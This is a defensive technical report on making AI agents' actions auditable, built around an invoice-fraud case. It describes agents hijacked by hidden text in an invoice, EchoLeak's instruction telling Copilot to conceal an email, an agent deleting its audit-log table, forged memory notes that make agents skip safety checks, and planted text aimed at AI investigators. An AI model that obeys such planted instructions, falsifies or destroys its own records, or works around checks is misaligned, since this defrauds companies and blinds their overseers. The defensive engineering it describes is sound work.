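*Action recoverability* is about whether an auditor can tell what the agent did. The paper measures it in two ways. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and *record fidelity* is the share of necessary details that the record preserves for the actions it covers. Suppose the company treats all seven events in the invoice case as relevant. If it kept only the controller's click and the payment order, coverage would be two in seven, or 29%. If it kept a brief line for every event, such as "vendor record updated" for E4, coverage would be 100% but fidelity would be low, because the log would leave out details such as which bank account the agent had entered.

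*Lifecycle coverage* concerns the stages around an action, such as retries, approvals and hand-offs to other agents. In the paper's example, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both steps but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version. Without those stages, an auditor can't distinguish a clean run from one in which the agent got around the check. The same could happen with the invoice. If the agent had first tried to pay the attacker's account and a check had refused because the account was not in the vendor's record, the edit at E4 would look like a way to get past that check. The paper measures both the share of stages that the record covers and the amount of activity in the missing ones, because some missing stages may contain far more steps than others.

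*Policy checkability* means the record contains enough to determine mechanically whether the agent followed a rule. The paper limits this to rules that software can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". It leaves rules that require judgment, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer, as an open problem.

*Responsibility attribution* means tracing an action back along the delegation chain to the person who started the run. *Evidence integrity* measures how well the record is protected against undetected changes, on a scale from no protection to digital signatures. The other four dimensions depend on evidence integrity, because anyone who can edit the record without detection can fake the evidence for all of them.

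Under the paper's definition, a run is auditable if it reaches a minimum score on each dimension. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the minimums, and a record with a high average can still have a serious gap. Suppose each of the seven events needs ten fields (an invented number), and the record has all of them except the contents of the approval screen. Fidelity is then 98.6%, but the missing field would show whether the controller approved the change of account.

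### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

An auditor who checks a rule against a record may find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record does not settle the question. Nian and colleagues call the third result *undecidable*. They prove that a rule is undecidable if it requires a field that is missing from the record of every step that could supply it. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and they call it "not a deep result". In practice, though, it means that logging more events can't make up for omitting a required field unless one of the new entries contains that field.

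Take the rule that *a payment to a changed account needs approval of that change*. To apply it to the invoice case, an auditor needs four things:

1. the account that received the payment at E7;
2. the vendor's old and new account numbers, with the time of the change at E4;
3. the approval at E6, including who gave it, when, and for which tool call;
4. what the approver saw at E5.

With all four, the check is simple. The agent changed the account at E4 and paid the new account at E7, so the rule applies. The controller gave an approval between those events, but the saved screen shows only an amount and a vendor's name. The controller approved a payment but not the change, so the agent's payment violated the rule.

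Without the fourth item, the log still shows a change, an approval and a payment, in that order. The company followed its rule if the screen displayed the change and broke it if the screen omitted the change, but the log is consistent with both. Adding exact times for E1 to E3 and complete logs of the company's last 10,000 payments would not help the auditor determine which happened. The controller could say what was on the screen, but has an obvious interest in the matter.

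The proposition applies only to fields required for the verdict in question. If a log known to be complete contained no approval between E4 and E7, the auditor could find a violation without knowing anything about a screen. Better records also can't clarify a vague rule. If the screen had displayed the attacker's account number without any sign that it was new, whether clicking "approve" counted as approval of the change would depend on what the company meant by its rule. A clearer rule would require the approver to see the old and new numbers side by side.

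Investigators can recover a field missing from the audit trail only if it was recorded or left a trace elsewhere, such as in a copy of the screen kept by the agent supplier. It is safer for the company to write its rules before it deploys the agent, list the fields each rule requires, and check whether a sample record gives a definite answer for every rule.

### A record for the seven events

The table lists what the company in the invoice case would need to preserve.

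| Field | Contents in the invoice case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | All the text the model received before each step, including the standing instructions, the controller's request (E1), the invoice with its hidden text (E2) and the vendor's record (E3) | What could have influenced the agent? |
| Source and content hash | The invoice's sender, mailbox and arrival time, and a hash of the original file (E2) | Where did the text come from, and is this the same file? |
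| Model and configuration version | The exact model, its settings, and the versions of the instructions and tools in use (E2–E7) | Which system acted, and can investigators run it again? |
| Tool arguments and results | The record the agent read (E3), the old and new account numbers (E4), and the amount, account and bank's reply (E7) | What did the agent do, and what changed? |
| Policy decision | The rule the software applied, its version, and whether it allowed the call (E3, E4, E7) | Did the company's controls permit the action? |
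| Approval | The screen as displayed (E5), and the person, time and exact tool call (E6) | What did the controller approve? |
| Retries and blocked attempts | Every repeated or refused call, or an explicit statement that there were none (E2–E7) | Did the agent work around a check? |
| Identity | The controller, the invoice agent and any other agent involved (E1–E7) | Whose authority did the agent use? |

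The first two rows together give the invoice's *provenance*, its recorded origin and path. The company should keep both the original PDF and the text extracted from it, because other software usually extracts the text before the model receives it. That software determines whether hidden text reaches the model, and a later version may treat the same file differently. A hash can prove that a stored invoice is the one the agent read, but it can't replace the file or the text because nobody can recover the invoice from it.

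For E4, the entry might look like this (all values are invented):

```
{
  "event": "E4",
  "time": "2026-12-05T09:02:14Z",
  "person": "controller@company.example",
  "agent": "invoice-agent-07",
  "model": "example-model-2026-11-03",
  "config": "ap-config-41",
  "input_copy": "run-2205/step-4",
  "input_hash": "7c1e90...",
  "tool": "update_vendor_account",
  "arguments": { "vendor": "V-1180", "account": "ACCT-9921" },
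  "result": { "status": "changed", "previous": "ACCT-4407" },
  "policy": { "rules": "ap-rules-12", "decision": "allow" },
  "approval": null,
  "attempt": 1
}
```

The "input_copy" entry gives the location of the full text that the model had received by this point, and "input_hash" lets an auditor check that nobody has swapped that text. The "previous" entry preserves the vendor's real account number, which the company needs to prove the change and reverse it. The "policy" entry shows that the company's rules allowed the edit, so those rules are at least partly at fault.

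The "approval" entry is empty on purpose. Nian and colleagues point out that an ordinary record does not distinguish a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that software could mark the beginning and end of each stage, though they treat the problem as unsolved. An explicit "null" also helps make this distinction, provided that the software writes it only after looking for an approval. If the software also writes "null" when the approval system is offline, the entry cannot show that approval was missing.

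### What monitoring software records by default

Many companies will base such a record on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the fields for a model call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend them to agents. Shared field names let a company read data from different products in one place.

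OpenTelemetry's conventions cover details such as the model's name, the number of tokens and the duration of a call. The text of prompts and responses is "opt-in", according to a guide from the monitoring company OpenObserve, so a developer has to turn it on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also marks the agent's tool definitions as opt-in.

With the defaults, the company in the invoice case could find out which model read the invoice at E2, how long it took and roughly how much text there was, but not what the hidden instructions were. The record for E4 would name the tool but could omit the new account number, because a model issues a tool call as part of its response, and the defaults leave the response out. The trail would therefore have high coverage but low fidelity. Leaving out this content is a sensible default because prompts often contain confidential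 material and take up a lot of storage. But it suits engineers looking for slow or expensive calls far better than it suits fraud investigators.

The format is also still changing. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) reported that the conventions for generative AI were still at the "Development" stage, that names and structures might change, and that the project had published no date for a stable version. A company should record which version of the conventions it used, because a search across two years of logs may otherwise miss entries that use a different name for the same information.

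Turning on all the optional content would fill in the first and fourth rows of the table, but probably not the rows on approvals and identity. Based on one survey of 17 tools from 2024, Nian and colleagues conclude that monitoring tools of this kind do not address responsibility attribution or evidence integrity. Some newer products may do better, and a company can check its own by looking for the screen from E5 in its logs.

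### Records for finding the cause

The five dimensions mainly cover whether an agent complied with the rules and who was responsible. Investigators also want to know why it acted as it did, which requires some additional records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators look for a chain of causes.

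"Incident Analysis for AI Agents" distinguishes three types of cause. *System factors* are weaknesses in how developers trained or built the agent, such as a missing filter for hidden text. *Contextual factors* are the conditions of the particular run, such as instructions planted in an invoice and the agent's permission to edit vendor records. *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent handled what it received, such as treating a sentence in the invoice as a command. "Cognitive" here is a label for observable mistakes and doesn't imply that agents think like people. An incident often involves all three types, and each suggests a different repair.

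To test these explanations, Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Much of this matches the table above, but some items go further:

- Inputs and outputs of every component around the model. If a filter examined the invoice before E2, its result would show whether it missed the hidden text or flagged it and was overruled.
- Logs of changes to the model and its surrounding software. These might reveal that the supplier had loosened the filter the day before.
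- The state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, and how the agent obtained access.
- The model's written reasoning, if there is any. It can provide useful leads, but the authors caution that it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

The list is meant to explain failures rather than check compliance, so it has no separate entry for human approvals or the company's own rules. A company that recorded only the items on this list might be able to explain why the agent changed the account but be unable to tell whether the controller approved the change.

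Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files. Public information is enough to identify the malicious email and the failure of Copilot's filters, but not to determine whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's request or recognized them as foreign and followed them anyway. According to Ezell and colleagues, investigators would need the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and documentation of Microsoft's defenses to settle this and to judge whether the repair was adequate.

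A deploying company may not have all of these records, and its suppliers may not keep theirs for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. In the invoice case, the first sign of trouble might be a reminder from the unpaid vendor, which could easily arrive after 30 days. The company should therefore keep its own copy of the model's inputs and outputs. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for agents that help with financial decisions or have access to accounts.

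### Deciding how much to keep

A full record of every run would contain a lot of personal and confidential information. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with data-protection rules that require companies to collect as little data as possible. They mention selective recording, redaction and encryption as options but do not offer a worked-out solution.

Redaction can make a rule impossible to check. If the company replaces every account number with asterisks, an auditor can't tell whether events E4 and E7 involved the same account. If it instead replaces each number with a unique code and uses that code wherever the number appears, the auditor can match the two events without seeing the number. The company can keep the list linking codes to account numbers separately, with stricter access.

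Delay is a smaller problem. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, the same research group's program, which checks each tool call before it runs and records the arguments, result, time and policy decision. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The tests provide little evidence about storage costs, and Aegis's records cover the tool calls rather than everything the model had read, which is usually the largest part of an audit record.

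A forthcoming international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging for AI systems in general. Under the 2025 draft (iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*), organizations are to choose which events to log according to risk and explain their criteria in the technical documentation. Events that trigger logging include user requests and their outcomes, potential attacks and human oversight. A log entry can consist of a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. The documentation must also cover failures, such as what the system does when the log runs out of space. In a finance department, an agent that kept making payments after its log was full would be a serious risk.

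According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. If a field turns out to matter only after E7, investigators will find it missing from the logs of E7 and every earlier run. For an agent that can make payments, it makes sense to record the complete input and all tool calls first and decide later what to keep. The company could delete most of the detail from runs in which the agent took no high-impact action, and keep the rest.

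Companies can't yet rely on a finished text of ISO/IEC 24970. The vote on the draft ended in February 2026. On June 5, Smith (2026) wrote in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage, and that a European companion standard meant to support the EU AI Act's logging requirements wasn't final either. An August bulletin from ISO (2026) did not list ISO/IEC 24970 among the newly published information technology standards. *Artificial intelligence*, an undated project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the standard a 2026 date but offers only the earlier draft for sale. A supplier that advertises compliance with the standard should be able to say which version it means.

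### Security flaws in six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues offer indirect evidence of how far existing agents are from producing such records. They scanned six well-known open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) with their program Agent Audit, which examines code without running it. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them, or 44%, as critical. Almost two-thirds of the findings involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

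The authors state that these findings measure security and do not directly measure auditability. They argue that the two are closely linked, since a system that does not check what goes into its tools is unlikely to produce trustworthy records of what those tools did. That is plausible, but the scan does not test it. A project could log every call in full or log nothing, whether or not its tools are secure.

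The 617 findings also call for some caution. Only 134 were in the program's highest confidence category. When the group scanned another project, the AI assistant OpenClaw, with a later version of the program, it automatically classified 615 of the 680 raw findings as likely false alarms. Several of the six projects are research software that no finance department would use, and the scan included no commercial products. The scan is reasonable evidence that developers of open-source agents often neglect basic protections, but weak evidence about what a company's invoice agent records.

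### The Copilot audit log defect

A defect in Microsoft 365 Copilot is more direct evidence, because it affected a commercial audit log that companies relied on. When a user asks Copilot to summarize a file, the log should record that Copilot accessed the file for that user. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that if he asked Copilot to summarize a file but not to link to it, Copilot did so and the file's name was missing from the log. He describes the defect in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

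An employee who wanted to copy confidential files before leaving for a competitor could have used this trick deliberately. But Korman found it by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, so he concluded that ordinary requests had probably left gaps in many companies' logs.

The defect illustrates the undecidability result. The log still contained an entry for the conversation with Copilot, so a count of events would have looked normal. But the entry did not name the file. If a company had a rule that only the personnel department may read salary files, nobody could have used that entry to decide whether the user had broken the rule.

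Korman triggered the gap with his own request and reports no test with instructions hidden in a document. But an attacker who can plant text in an agent's input can ask for an answer without links as easily as a user can. Shah and Kathrotia advise that the software around the model should write the audit records. That advice applies here too, so the part of the software that opens the file should write the entry.

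Microsoft's response is known mainly from Korman's account. He reported the problem at once, and on July 10, while Microsoft's tracking page still listed the problem as being reproduced, he noticed that Copilot's behavior had changed. On August 2, Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on August 17 and that he could publish the next day. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and declined to give it a CVE number, the identifier that security teams use to track publicly known flaws. Its reasons were that customers did not have to install anything and that the flaw was not critical. Korman accepts that the second reason matches Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. On August 14, Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

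Microsoft may have had much earlier notice of the logging problem. heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix.

The repair seems to have worked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test in which Copilot was asked to summarize a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the new audit record included the files Copilot had consulted. The fix can't fill in older entries, so a file's absence from a company's Copilot log for the period before August 18, 2025 doesn't prove that nobody used Copilot to read that file. Companies that didn't hear about the defect may still assume it does.

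More complete records can create more work. The law firm Redgrave warns, according to Office 365 for IT Pros, that if a log shows which files Copilot consulted, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly. That is a reason to involve lawyers in logging decisions, but a company that avoids keeping such records loses evidence it might need to defend itself.

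Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, also had gaps in its logs. Datadog Security Labs found that some changes to agents' settings did not produce the log entries described in Microsoft's documentation. In the invoice case, a gap like that could hide who had given the agent permission to edit vendor records.

Both discoveries came from people who performed a known action and then looked for it in the log. A company can do the same before its agent handles real money. It could run a harmless invoice with hidden text through all seven events in a test system, then ask someone who was not involved to work out from the record alone what the agent read, which account it changed and what the approver saw.

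## Protecting the record from alteration and loss

A test before deployment can show that the agent's actions reach the log. After an $88,000 loss, the company also has to show that nobody has changed the log since. Several parties might have done so:

- A hijacked agent that can write to its own log can falsify it. The hidden text at E2 could tell the agent to record E4 as "vendor details checked, no change".
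- An administrator may have let the agent edit vendor records without approval. By changing the entry for E4, the administrator could make it look as if the controller had approved the new account.
- The agent supplier may hold the only copy of the approval screen from E5, which shows that its product left out the change. It might delete that copy on purpose or under a routine schedule.

Entries can also disappear by accident, for example when a database crashes before it has saved the newest ones.

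### A gateway between the agent and its tools

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, give an example of an agent destroying evidence of its own data theft. A user asks the agent to summarize customer feedback. Text planted in the feedback leads the agent to make a single tool call with a database command that reads the users table and then deletes the "audit_log" table.

The company can prevent this by having a *gateway*, a separate program between the agent and its tools, keep the log. At E4, the agent sends its request to the gateway. The gateway checks the request against the company's rules, records the request and the decision, passes the request to the accounting system and records the result. It copies the new account number from the request, so the attacker can't falsify that number in the log without also changing where the money goes. The agent needs no access to the log.

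This works only if every request goes through the gateway. If the agent has its own password for the accounting system, it can send requests there directly, and the gateway won't record them. The company should therefore give such credentials to the gateway and not to the agent.

Yuan and colleagues' Aegis is a gateway of this kind. It extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, checks it against 22 patterns typical of known attacks, and applies the company's own policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. When it holds a call, the agent waits for up to five minutes while a reviewer looks at the tool's name and full arguments. If Aegis had held the call at E4, the reviewer would have seen the attacker's account number rather than the agent's summary.

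In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared collection before they ran. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that resembled a known attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99% of calls the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds.

Yuan and colleagues chose the 48 attacks themselves from documented techniques, so the perfect score shows only that Aegis recognizes attacks they already knew about. They acknowledge that it may miss new variants, and since its code is public, an attacker can look up the patterns and avoid them. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

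The invoice case also looks different from the attacks most of the patterns describe, such as malicious database commands and attempts to open password files. The call at E4 contains only a vendor number and an account number, in the format the accounting system expects. Aegis would probably let it through unless the company had written a policy for changes of bank details. It would still record the call, and that record is more useful to an investigator than the block rate.

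### Hash chains

A gateway keeps the agent away from the log, but an administrator can still edit it. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. Each entry gets a hash (the short fingerprint described earlier) computed from the entry and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)
```

Here e_i is the entry for event *i*, h_i is its hash, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars join the data on either side. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The software has to write entries in a strict format so that an auditor can reproduce each hash.

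Suppose the administrator adds the controller's name to E4's empty "approval" field. The table shows the correct hashes before and after the edit. The values are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Event | Hash of the original log | Hash after the edit to E4 |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 5b0e | 5b0e |
| E2 | c914 | c914 |
| E3 | 27fa | 27fa |
| E4 | e06d | 91b3 |
| E5 | 384c | d5e8 |
| E6 | af71 | 06c2 |
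| E7 | 1d95 | 7ba4 |

The hashes for E5, E6 and E7 change even though nobody touched those entries, because each hash depends on the one before it. If the administrator leaves the old hashes in the log, an auditor who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch at E4. If the administrator corrects only the hash at E4, the mismatch moves to E5.

But the formula contains no secret, so an administrator with write access can recompute all four hashes in a fraction of a second and leave a false log with a valid chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, acknowledges that a complete rewrite is detectable only if someone has stored the latest hash elsewhere. An auditor who had noted "1d95" after E7 would see that the log now ends in "7ba4" instead.

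Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because E1 to E6 still form a valid chain without E7. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a chained and signed log in which the check caught changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool and arguments, as well as a forged signature. It did not catch deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

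### Entries lost in a crash

A crash can cut off the end of a chain in the same way. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a program that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and records each decision in a hash chain. He sent it requests, kept his own list of the answers, and killed its database during the run. In one set-up, the database confirmed each entry shortly before saving it to disk. Every chain in that set-up passed verification after the restart, even though seven decisions that the program had already announced were missing over five runs, at least one in each.

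To keep actions from going unrecorded, the gateway should save each entry before it allows the action. Shaw tested this order with a database that confirmed entries only after saving them. His 70 tests covered normal operation and 13 kinds of failure, including crashes, a broken network and a full disk. Among 155,946 requests, he found no announced decision missing from the chain. He ran everything on one laptop and did not test a power failure, so a company should repeat the tests on its own system.

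The company must also decide what happens when the gateway can't write a record. It can refuse the action, or let it proceed and leave a marker that the gateway did not check it. For payments and changes of bank details, refusing is clearly better, since a late payment costs far less than an unrecorded theft. The product Shaw tested lets actions proceed by default, so a company would have to change that setting to refuse them.

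Saving first slows the system, because the entries in one chain have to wait for each other. Shaw's system sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer, which would be too slow for some large services but is more than enough for an agent that pays invoices.

Saving first also means the log can contain actions that never happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests got a recorded decision but no answer, because a failure occurred between the two. An entry showing that the payment at E7 was allowed therefore doesn't prove that the agent sent it. Investigators also need the bank's reply or a bank statement.

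### Signatures

The gateway can sign each hash to stop an administrator from recomputing the chain. The signer creates a digital signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An administrator without the private key cannot produce a valid replacement for E4. The bank can check the entry without access to the company's systems.

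The agent must not have access to the signing key, or a hijacked agent could sign false entries. Signatures also have to remain secure for as long as the company may need the record. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a control layer that gives agents identities based on both a common signature method and one designed to withstand quantum computers. A company could sign its logs with the same combination.

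Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change the record without detection. Level 1 prevents deletion and reordering, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 includes digital signatures. But even at level 3, whoever holds the private key can rewrite the whole log and sign it again. In the invoice case, the deploying company holds the key. If it is in a dispute with its supplier or insurer about who should pay, the other party has good reason not to accept the company's signature as proof that the company changed nothing.

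Signing a log after an incident helps even less. Nian and colleagues point out that a late signature protects the record only from the time of signing onward. If the company signed its log a week after E7, someone could have edited E4 during that week.

An attacker might also steal the key. Schneier and Kelsey's late-1990s paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a classic defense, which uses secret keys shared with a trusted second machine instead of public signatures. After each entry, the logging machine replaces its key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. Reversing a hash is infeasible, so an attacker who takes over the machine just after E4 gets the key for E5 but can't compute the keys for E1 to E4. The trusted machine received the first key, so it can compute the others and check every entry.

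The scheme also makes it possible to detect when the end of a log has been removed. Each log must finish with a closing entry, and an attacker who arrived after E4 could not cut the log back to E2 and close it there, because the key needed to do so no longer exists. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the machine can make it log anything from then on, and that cryptography can only reveal a deletion, not prevent it. They also assume that the machine is uncompromised at the start. An administrator who had secretly copied the first key could forge the whole log.

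### Merkle trees

A long hash chain is slow to check. To confirm that E4 belongs to a log whose latest hash is known, an auditor has to recompute every later link, and a busy company may have millions. A *Merkle tree* shortens the work by arranging the hashes in a tree. The software hashes each entry, then keeps pairing the results and hashing each pair until a single *root* hash remains, which changes if any entry changes.

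The seven events fit into a tree with eight places, one of them empty. To prove that E4 is in it, the company gives the auditor the entry for E4 and three hashes:

1. the hash of E3, which the auditor combines with the hash of E4;
2. the joint hash of E1 and E2, which the auditor combines with the result;
3. the joint hash of E5, E6, E7 and the empty place, which completes the root.

If the result matches the root the auditor already has, E4 is genuine. This is called an *inclusion proof*. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The company can therefore prove one entry to the bank without handing over its other vendors' invoices.

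In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* adapted Merkle trees to logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was present, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. They also showed how to prove that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. An auditor who has the roots from after E3 and after E7 can use such a proof to confirm that E1 to E3 are still the same. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for the certificates that identify websites, relies on similar proofs, and *Right to History* (2026) applies the idea to the actions of AI agents.

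Schneier and Kelsey assumed that the logging machine was honest until somebody attacked it. Crosby and Wallach assume that it may be dishonest from the start, which fits a company that investigates itself. Their scheme protects the record only if auditors collect the signed roots and demand proofs, and at least one auditor is honest.

A dishonest company could also keep two logs, one in which the controller approved the change of account and one in which nobody did. Each would have a valid hash tree and valid signatures. The company could show one log to the insurer and the other to the supplier, and neither would notice unless they compared root hashes.

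### Outside witnesses

A *witness* is an independent organization that routinely does this comparison. At regular intervals, the company sends it a *checkpoint*, which contains the current root and the number of entries. The witness checks that the new log extends the one it saw last time, then adds its signature. It doesn't need to see any invoices to do this. In *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification for such signatures, the signature means that the witness has verified that the checkpoint is consistent with what came before.

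Once a witness has signed a checkpoint with seven entries, the company can't present a log that ends at E6 or has a different E4 without contradicting that signature. A dishonest witness could sign an altered log for the company, so an auditor can require signatures from several witnesses. If three of five must sign, any two groups of three have at least one witness in common. The company could therefore get enough signatures on two conflicting logs only if at least one witness broke the rules by signing both.

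Witnesses can't protect entries until they see a checkpoint that includes them. In Shaw's exports, up to several hundred events at a time had no checkpoint yet. For high-impact actions such as the payment at E7, a company could close this gap by acting only after witnesses have signed a checkpoint that includes E4 to E6, though this would delay the payment.

*Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed mandates, takes a simpler approach in which an outside service puts a signed time on each checkpoint. This proves that the checkpoint's root existed by then, but the auditor still has to check that each root extends the last. Another simpler option is for a company to copy its latest hash to storage that its own administrators can't overwrite. The design in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) offers less protection. It produces signed receipts for decisions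 about agents, but the paper states that it has no witness.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that witnesses are not concerned with a log's contents. They do not check whether an entry is true, so they would sign a checkpoint that included a false one.

They also can't reveal an event that the gateway never recorded. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the company, but this can only mean that no recorded entry is missing. To find unrecorded events, the company needs a second source. Every payment on its bank statement should have a log entry like the one for E7, and every change in the accounting system's own history should have one like that for E4. If the accounting system shows a new bank account for the vendor that isn't in the gateway's log, the agent may have bypassed the gateway, or someone may have changed the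 account by hand.

A similar comparison can help reveal whether a supplier has removed entries from its log. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that separate machines regularly record each other's latest hash in their own logs. If the company's log contained the supplier's latest hash from just after E5, any history the supplier later presented without E5 would not match that hash. The mismatch would prove only that something was missing, so the company would still need its own copy of the screen to know what the controller saw.

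### Forged entries in an agent's memory

Many agents also keep notes, usually called *memory*, which they read before they act. An attacker can manipulate these notes like other input, so investigators can't rely on them as a log.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studies attacks in which someone adds a false note to an agent's memory stating that the agent has already completed a safety check. In the invoice case, the note might be "new bank details for this vendor confirmed by phone". It contains no command, but an agent that relies on it will skip the call. The attacker needs a way to write to the memory, such as a compromised plug-in, which is harder than sending an invoice. But an agent that saves summaries of what it reads might copy an attacker's claim into its own notes.

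The tests covered three tasks: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. With no defense, carefully worded false notes made an agent running GPT-4o skip the check in 295 of 300 trials. A filter called SENTINEL, which looks for suspicious phrases, stopped the obvious forgeries but, with GPT-4o, none of the reworded ones. It also discarded some genuine notes because they used the same words as the forgeries.

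Signatures did not help either. The attacker wrote through a plug-in that had permission to add notes, so the false notes carried valid signatures, and about 99% of the reworded attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. Signatures in an audit log have the same limit. If an entry says the vendor confirmed the account, its signature can prove which program wrote the entry, but not that anyone called the vendor.

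Rahman and Kim propose ignoring the wording of the notes. In their design, the trusted code that carries out safety checks records each check in a separate hash chain protected by a secret key. When the agent tries to skip a check, the software looks for a record of that check on the same subject. If it finds none, or if the chain is damaged, it makes the agent do the check. With this defense, none of the false notes succeeded on any of the three models, and the software never blocked a justified skip.

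A defense that repeated the check every time also stopped every attack, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The separate record is useful mainly where checks take a lot of time or money. A second phone call before a change of bank details takes a few minutes, so a company may prefer to require the call every time.

The design also protects only the decisions a company connects to it. An old check remains valid indefinitely unless the company sets an expiry date. If the record for the invoice case named only the vendor, a call from last year about the old account could justify skipping the call about the new one, so the record should include the account number.

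Rahman and Kim also found that the false notes worked better on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the threat grows as models improve. Three models from 2024 are too few to support that conclusion for models in late 2026.

### Secrets and personal data in the log

A full record of the invoice case contains names, email addresses, bank details and perhaps the token that authorized the payment. Anyone who can read it may be able to commit another fraud. All the protections described so far make this problem worse, because they are meant to stop anyone from removing an entry.

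The gateway can replace a token's secret value with an identifier in the record, because an auditor only needs to know which token the agent used. Passwords in the text of an email are harder to find automatically, and a filter will miss some of them, so the company should treat all stored input as secret. It has three main ways to do this, and each loses some evidence.

The first is a *hashed reference*. The log contains only a hash of the sensitive data, and the data stays elsewhere, such as in the company's mail system. A hash can identify the invoice from E2 but can't replace it, so the hidden instructions are lost if every copy of the invoice is gone.

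Short data, such as an eight-digit account number, needs extra care because a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possible values until one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing it, and storing that number with the original data. The company can later reveal both to prove what the account number was, but if it loses the random number, the hash no longer proves anything. If the software uses a new random number each time, an auditor who sees only the hashes can't tell whether E4 and E7 involved the same account.

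With *separate encrypted storage*, the company keeps the full data but encrypts it and restricts who has the keys. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme gives each entry its own encryption key and computes the hash chain from the encrypted text. An auditor can then check the whole chain without reading the entries, and receive keys only for certain types of entry. In the invoice case, an outside auditor with keys to the approvals but not the emails could establish that nobody had approved the change of account, but not that hidden text had prompted it. The company can also lose the evidence by losing either the keys or the storage.

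*Key deletion* lets a company get rid of data without breaking the chain. Destroying the only key to the encrypted text makes every copy unreadable, including those in old backups. *aiAuthZ* instead clears the encrypted contents once they reach a set age. It keeps the rest of each entry, marks the contents as removed, and adds the removal to the chain. An auditor can still verify the chain because the hashes cover fingerprints of the contents rather than the encrypted text.

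After such a deletion, the company could still prove that the agent changed the vendor's account at E4 and that its rules allowed this. But it could no longer show what the agent read in the invoice or repeat the run with the same input, so it couldn't tell an honest error from manipulation. How long the law requires or permits a company to keep the data is a separate question, but the company should be able to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects fraud. It should also use a different key for each run, so that deleting one run doesn't destroy the others.

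Deleting records is also an easy way to hide evidence, so the company should record who ordered each deletion and under which rule, and no administrator should be able to order one alone. Crosby and Wallach describe logs that can prove a deletion removed only entries that an agreed rule allowed, such as those above a certain age.

### Planted text that another AI reads later

An accurate log of E2 contains the attacker's hidden instructions word for word. If the company later uses an AI system to search the log for the cause of the loss, that system will read them too. The attacker could prepare for this by adding a sentence such as "this change was part of a routine bank migration that the vendor confirmed". The EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, and the same kind of instruction could work on an AI that writes incident reports.

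Hashes and signatures don't protect against the planted text, because it is a genuine part of the record. Removing it would destroy the best evidence of the attack. Rahman and Kim's results also suggest a filter for suspicious phrases would be unreliable, though they tested agents reading their own notes, not AI systems investigating incidents.

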